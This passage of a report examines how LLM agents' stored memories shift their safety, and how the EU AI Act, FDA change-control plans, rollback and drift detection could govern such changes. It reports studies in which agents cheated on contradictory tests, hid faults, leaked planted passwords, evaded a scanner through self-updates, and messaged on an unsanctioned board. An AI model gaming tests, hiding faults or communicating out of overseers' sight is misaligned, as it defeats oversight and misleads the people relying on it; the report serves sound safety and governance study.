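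Ordinary memories also seem to have made some responses safer. On the browser tasks, the percentages from Zhao's annotators are consistent with 11 of Claude's responses going from safe to unsafe. But Claude's unsafe total rose by only five, so about six others probably went from unsafe to safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports similar changes in both directions. After agents received harmless skills, 50 attempts became unsafe, and 11 of the 165 previously unsafe attempts were no longer unsafe. Of those 50 attempts, 24 broke a safety rule without achieving the harmful goal.

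*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the strongest contrary result. In seven models, safety improved by 9 to 52 per cent when a harmful request came after ordinary tasks unrelated to safety, instead of at the start of the conversation. On Zhao's explanation, a record of completed tasks should have reduced safety.

The two results may both be right, because one group of agents read a full conversation and the other read short lessons extracted from earlier work. Such a difference mattered in software tests by Liang and colleagues, where Sonnet 5 hid faults in 82 per cent of attempts with its own notes but in fewer than 1 per cent with the raw record of the same sessions. Perhaps a summary keeps the action but loses the circumstances that justified it. However, raw records made agents much less safe in some of Liang's other tests, so this can't be the whole explanation.

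A stronger model may resist some of these effects. Liang and colleagues used 348 programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. After ten sessions of legitimate test repairs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 per cent, while that of Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18 to 19 per cent. Memory still affected Fable 5 in other ways. After users had asked for tougher criticism, it reported flaws in 54 per cent of sound arguments, whereas no model had exceeded 4 per cent without notes.

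### From test agents to products

The percentages in these studies don't estimate how often a commercial agent causes harm, because nearly all the test cases are harmful requests or traps, which are probably a small part of what people ask a real product. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built their hardest set from questions on which at least one memory system had already failed, and they warn against treating its results as rates in actual use. On a random sample of ordinary questions, they found the same upward trend at lower rates.

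The agents also had fewer protections than many products have. SE-Agent's model had a one-sentence instruction before the memories, while a company might add detailed rules, filters and limits on what the agent can do without approval. A payment system that requires a person's signature would stop an agent from changing an account, whatever its notes contain.

Memory systems differ too. Liang's team loaded the agent's note into every new session, whereas a product that retrieves only relevant memories might never show a note about deleting files to an agent handling payments. But a product in use for a year may have far more notes than any of these agents had, written by a succession of different models.

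The test closest to a real product used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used its built-in memory and planted fake passwords among its files. As the agent stored more memories of routine work, it exposed the passwords more often. The software was real, but the researchers prepared the agent's history and the test questions. Liang and colleagues leave tests of deployed memory systems, with real users and long histories, to future work.

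## Rules and tools for controlling changes outside the model

An agent's memories can make it less safe while its weights stay the same. Suppose a company tests an AI product, sells it, and lets it collect notes for a year. The company may have to test the product again if the law counts those notes as a change to it.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or work as part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider, usually its developer, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. After a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment.

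The full definition, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, a law firm's copy of that part of the Act, amounts to this:

substantial modification = a change after sale, and not planned in the first assessment, and (compliance affected or intended purpose changed)

Whether a change is a substantial modification depends on its effect, wherever in the system it occurs. Suppose a vendor's tool ranks job applicants with a frozen language model. The vendor changes the system prompt from "Rank applicants by relevant experience" to "Prefer applicants with unbroken careers", which puts women who took time off to raise children at a disadvantage. If this affects the tool's compliance, the edit is a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned and assessed it before the tool went on sale. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would not be a substantial modification.

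The Act is less clear about how certain the effect on compliance must be. The definition covers a change that affects compliance, while an explanatory passage, the European Commission's *Recital 128*, mentions any change that "may affect" it. A vendor often can't tell whether a new prompt affects compliance until it has tested the prompt.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a research centre that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, proposes that regulators list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks. Its list includes new tools, altered filters and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". The edit about unbroken careers unlocks no capability, so it is unclear whether even this list would cover it.

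In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer starts using a recruitment tool to assess its own staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and give it the provider's duties. In another, the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's own settings page. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and CERRE leaves open whether it is a substantial modification.

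CERRE also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores help set the alarm thresholds in another. A planned update improves the scores, but the alarms become less reliable because their makers had tested them with the old scores. As with Cloudflare's permission change, the harm occurs in a part that nobody changed, possibly without any system having undergone a substantial modification.

### Whether a memory counts as a change

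Suppose the recruitment tool also keeps notes on managers' decisions. After six months it has 400, many of them about rejected applicants who lived far from the office, and it has begun to rank such applicants lower. The Act could support at least three views of the notes:

| If the notes are | Does the tool need a new assessment? | Support in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | No, because the system hasn't changed | Input data includes data that a system acquires and uses to produce an output |
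| Learning that the vendor planned | No, if the changes stay within the limits already assessed | Recital 128 exempts planned changes in systems that continue to "learn" |
| An unplanned change | Yes, if compliance is affected | The definition of substantial modification |

Treating the notes as input data makes sense for one conversation but less so over six months, because by then the same application would get a different rank. The notes are not training data either, because the Act uses that term only for data that adjusts a system's learnable parameters.

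Planned learning seems the best fit. Recital 128 describes systems that keep learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which an agent can do with frozen weights. But the recital also refers to changes in "the algorithm", and a note the agent saves may not be part of the algorithm.

Even on this view, the vendor must have determined the changes in advance, and it can't list notes the tool hasn't written yet. It could instead set limits, such as which subjects the notes may cover and how far the ranks of 200 test applicants may move. CERRE says that changes beyond the limits in the original risk assessment could fall outside the exemption. It also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment, and a vendor that defines it broadly will have to repeat it less often.

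The definition is also hard to apply to changes that accumulate. It refers to "a change", but each of the 400 notes may have little effect by itself. If the vendor compares the tool only with yesterday's version, it may never find a substantial modification. Comparing it with the version in the original assessment, which CERRE treats as the reference point, would show the total change.

The vendor would usually make this judgement itself. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems for employment, education and most other listed uses assess their own systems, without an outside body. Systems below the high-risk level need no conformity assessment at all. The rule would therefore not normally apply to a general chatbot, and it would have done little about xAI's edits to Grok's prompt.

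An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026). In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

The Act covers high-risk systems already in use by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Adding a note to an agent's memory seems unlikely to count as such a change. A company might therefore release an agent in November 2027 and let its memory grow for years without an assessment, unless regulators decide that enough notes amount to a significant design change.

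### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, medical device manufacturers can get permission for some changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding. The scheme is already in use, unlike the EU's duties for high-risk systems.

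The FDA recommends that a plan describe each modification, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects skin cancer might plan to retrain it on pictures from a new camera and release the new version only if it still found at least 92 per cent of the cancers in a fixed set of test images. The guidance covers both automatic and manually installed updates, and allows updates to differ between hospitals.

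A manufacturer could include prompt edits in a plan if it described them narrowly and said how it would test them. Without a plan, it would have to assess whether an edit could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and changing even one sentence can. But the guidance deals largely with retraining, so it is less useful to a manufacturer whose model is frozen.

A growing memory is harder to plan for, because the FDA wants modifications to be specific enough to test, and "the device will learn from doctors' corrections" is too vague. A workable plan might let the device remember only each hospital's preferred report layout, retest it after every 50 notes, and restore the last set of notes that passed if it fails. Here too, it is unclear whether each note is a modification or just data that the device reads.

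### A test for stored changes

Both sets of rules work best when people can describe a change before it happens. In their June 2026 survey, *Always-On Agents*, Ding and colleagues propose a test for what should be possible afterwards. They count adaptation as a net gain only if the system can "identify, de-authorize, and revert" the particular stored change that later caused harm. De-authorising a memory stops it from influencing what the agent does. Reverting it restores what was there before, including in anything the agent derived from it.

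A delay in removing an outdated note can wipe out everything the note saved. Suppose a note saves a company £2 a day for 100 days, and then a change in the company's prices makes the same note cost £30 a day. If the company removes the note after one day, it is still £170 ahead. If it takes a week, it loses £210, which is more than the £200 the note saved.

Taken literally, the test is too strict. An agent that cannot undo anything could still do more good than harm if its bad memories were rare and did little harm. Ding and colleagues also make a more defensible claim, that a system unable to revert a harmful update has not shown that its learning is under control, however high it scores. Memento-Skills meets part of this standard, because it restores a skill's old version when an edit fails its immediate test, but the standard also covers harm that people discover months later.

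Few researchers have studied rollback. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 66 deal with forgetting it and 27 with rollback. Those 27 cover different operations, such as restoring a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task and compensating for a payment. The count covers research rather than products, so simple rollback may be more common in practice. For example, anyone whose agent keeps its memory in plain text files, as OpenClaw does, can save old versions in Git.

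### Following one bad memory

Suppose the photo-printing company has an agent that handles complaints. In March a batch of albums leaves the factory with scratched covers. A manager tells the agent to refund those customers without asking for photographs of the damage, and the agent saves note 118: "Refund damaged albums without asking for a photograph." In June an accountant finds 60 such refunds for albums from other batches.

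The company can investigate only if it has kept the right records. For each refund, the log should show the customer's request, the versions of the model and system prompt, the notes the agent read, and what it did. Each note also needs a record of who or what produced it, which engineers call its provenance. Ding and colleagues point out that if nobody saved this information at the time, investigators can inspect the current memory but can't reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

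The log shows that the agent read note 118 before 52 of the 60 refunds. This doesn't prove that the note caused them, because the agent would retrieve a note about refunds whenever somebody asked for a refund. So the engineers run the 60 requests again, with and without the note, on a copy of the system that can't make payments. If the agent asks for a photograph in 10 per cent of runs with the note and 95 per cent without it, they have good evidence that the note caused the refunds.

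The comparison could also mislead the engineers. If note 140 gives the same advice, the agent may still skip the photograph when they remove only one of the two notes, so each note would look harmless until they removed both.

Once they suspect note 118, they should block the agent from retrieving it but keep a copy for the investigation. Burgess had the same concern about broken servers. Making the note less likely to come up is not enough, because the agent can still retrieve it when asked the right question.

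Adding a correction may not work either. In one study that Ding and colleagues cite, agents usually violated a user's earlier correction, even when they had retrieved it.

The engineers need to retest the agent before putting it back to work. They can check directly whether any search still returns note 118, but they need many runs to see whether the note still affects the agent's behaviour. An agent that still skipped the photograph 5 per cent of the time would pass 20 tests in a row 36 per cent of the time, and 100 in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. They should also check that the agent still gives prompt refunds for the scratched batch, since that part of the original instruction was right.

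### Why deleting the note may not be enough

By June the agent may have used note 118 to write other things. Suppose that in April it summarised a month of notes, including note 118, as "Customers value quick refunds, so avoid asking for evidence", and in May it turned the summary into a skill for handling complaints. Another agent then copied the skill. Deleting note 118 would leave the summary and both copies of the skill in place. Ding and colleagues write that a deleted fact may also survive in search indexes, saved prompts and raw logs, and they cite work in which supposedly forgotten information reappeared when people asked for it indirectly.

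If the system records which notes the agent read when it wrote each new one, engineers can trace later notes back to note 118. One method in the survey withdraws everything derived from an invalid memory and republishes only the items that pass a new check. Ding and colleagues report that this reduced agents' exposure to invalid memories almost to zero. But the method needs complete records, and many systems discard a summary's sources.

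Complete records can also implicate too much. Suppose the agent reads three notes, chosen at random, before it writes each new one. If 10 per cent of the existing notes descend from note 118, the chance that a new note will too is:

1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent

When 30 per cent of the notes descend from the bad one, the chance is 66 per cent. Before long most of the memory has some connection with the bad note, although much of it may be sound. The company could restore a copy of the whole memory from before March, but it would lose everything useful the agent has learned since. Otherwise a person or another model has to check each descendant separately.

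Thorough records can also conflict with privacy. If note 118 had contained a customer's name and she had asked the company to erase it, the company could not have removed it from a log designed to prevent changes.

Changing the memory cannot recover the 60 refunds. The company can ask customers to return the money, but that is a new action with its own costs, and some will refuse. Customers have also received messages saying they do not need to send photographs.

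Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat an action. If engineers restore it to a state saved just before it refunded a customer £40, it may find the complaint unanswered and send a second refund. A payment system can reject an exact duplicate, but if the agent words the new request slightly differently, the system treats it as a separate payment. To prevent this, engineers can keep records of completed actions and their results outside the saved state, so that the restored agent gets the old result instead of acting again.

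### Amazon's advice on drift in agents

Some companies now apply the methods of server management to agents' instructions. *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives examples that would have been familiar to server administrators in 2012. In one, a manual adjustment makes an agent behave differently in live use than in testing. In another, somebody changes a safety setting during an emergency. Amazon also warns customers not to treat system prompts as low-risk and skip the approval process.

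Its remedy begins with an approved baseline for each agent. Customers should keep prompts, safety settings and similar instructions in a store that saves every version, and require a documented reason and sign-off for each change in live use. They should also regularly take and compare snapshots of the settings in development, testing and live use, and investigate any difference that no approved change explains. Amazon sells several of the tools it recommends, but the advice doesn't depend on them.

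This suits text that people write. If xAI's software had accepted prompts only from such a store, an employee would have had to bypass the store to make the unreviewed change of May 2025.

Comparing a live agent with its test copy works less well for the agent's own notes, which Amazon's page doesn't mention. In the recruitment example, the live agent should have notes that the test copy lacks, because it has met real applicants. A comparison would report 400 unapproved differences, most of them harmless. The company could have a person approve each note, but that would limit how fast the agent learns to how fast the person can read.

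### Checking a setting and checking a sentence

Facebook's validators could immediately reject a setting outside its permitted range, without running the program that used it. Software can check a note's length, author and date, but it has no comparable test for whether the advice applies. For example, "Refund damaged albums without asking for a photograph" is well-formed English and was good advice for one batch, but it may be wrong for others.

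| Outside state | What software can check before use | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A number in a settings file | Type and permitted range | Whether the value is a good choice |
| A program inside a skill | Whether it runs and passes its tests | Cases that the tests leave out |
| A sentence in memory | Length, source, date, forbidden words | What the model will do after reading it |

Engineers can usually find the code that reads a setting and work out what each value will do, but the effect of a sentence in a prompt depends on the request and on the rest of the prompt. If an agent has 200 notes and retrieves three at a time, it can receive 1,313,400 combinations. Adding one note creates 19,900 more, so testing that note by itself covers very little of what may happen.

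Another model can check each note for danger, but its judgement doesn't prove that the note is safe. Lin and colleagues tested an agent framework called Hermes, whose security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that entered through the agent's updates to itself. A scanner has even less to detect in an honest mistake, such as note 118, than in deliberate attacks like these.

Companies can instead apply strict checks to the agent's actions. A refund has an amount, an account and an order number, so ordinary software can require a person's approval above £50 or a photograph for any album outside the scratched batch. Ding and colleagues describe a system that translates written policies into logical rules and checks each of the agent's requests against them before carrying it out. Such rules apply whatever the agent has read, but they won't catch an action that is permitted but unwise, such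 as a £40 refund to somebody whose album was fine.

Checks on memory also cover only the stores that somebody has listed, and agents may use others. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI agents, reported that agents under evaluation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. A limit on payments would still apply to an agent that had read such a message, as long as every payment went through the software that enforces the limit.
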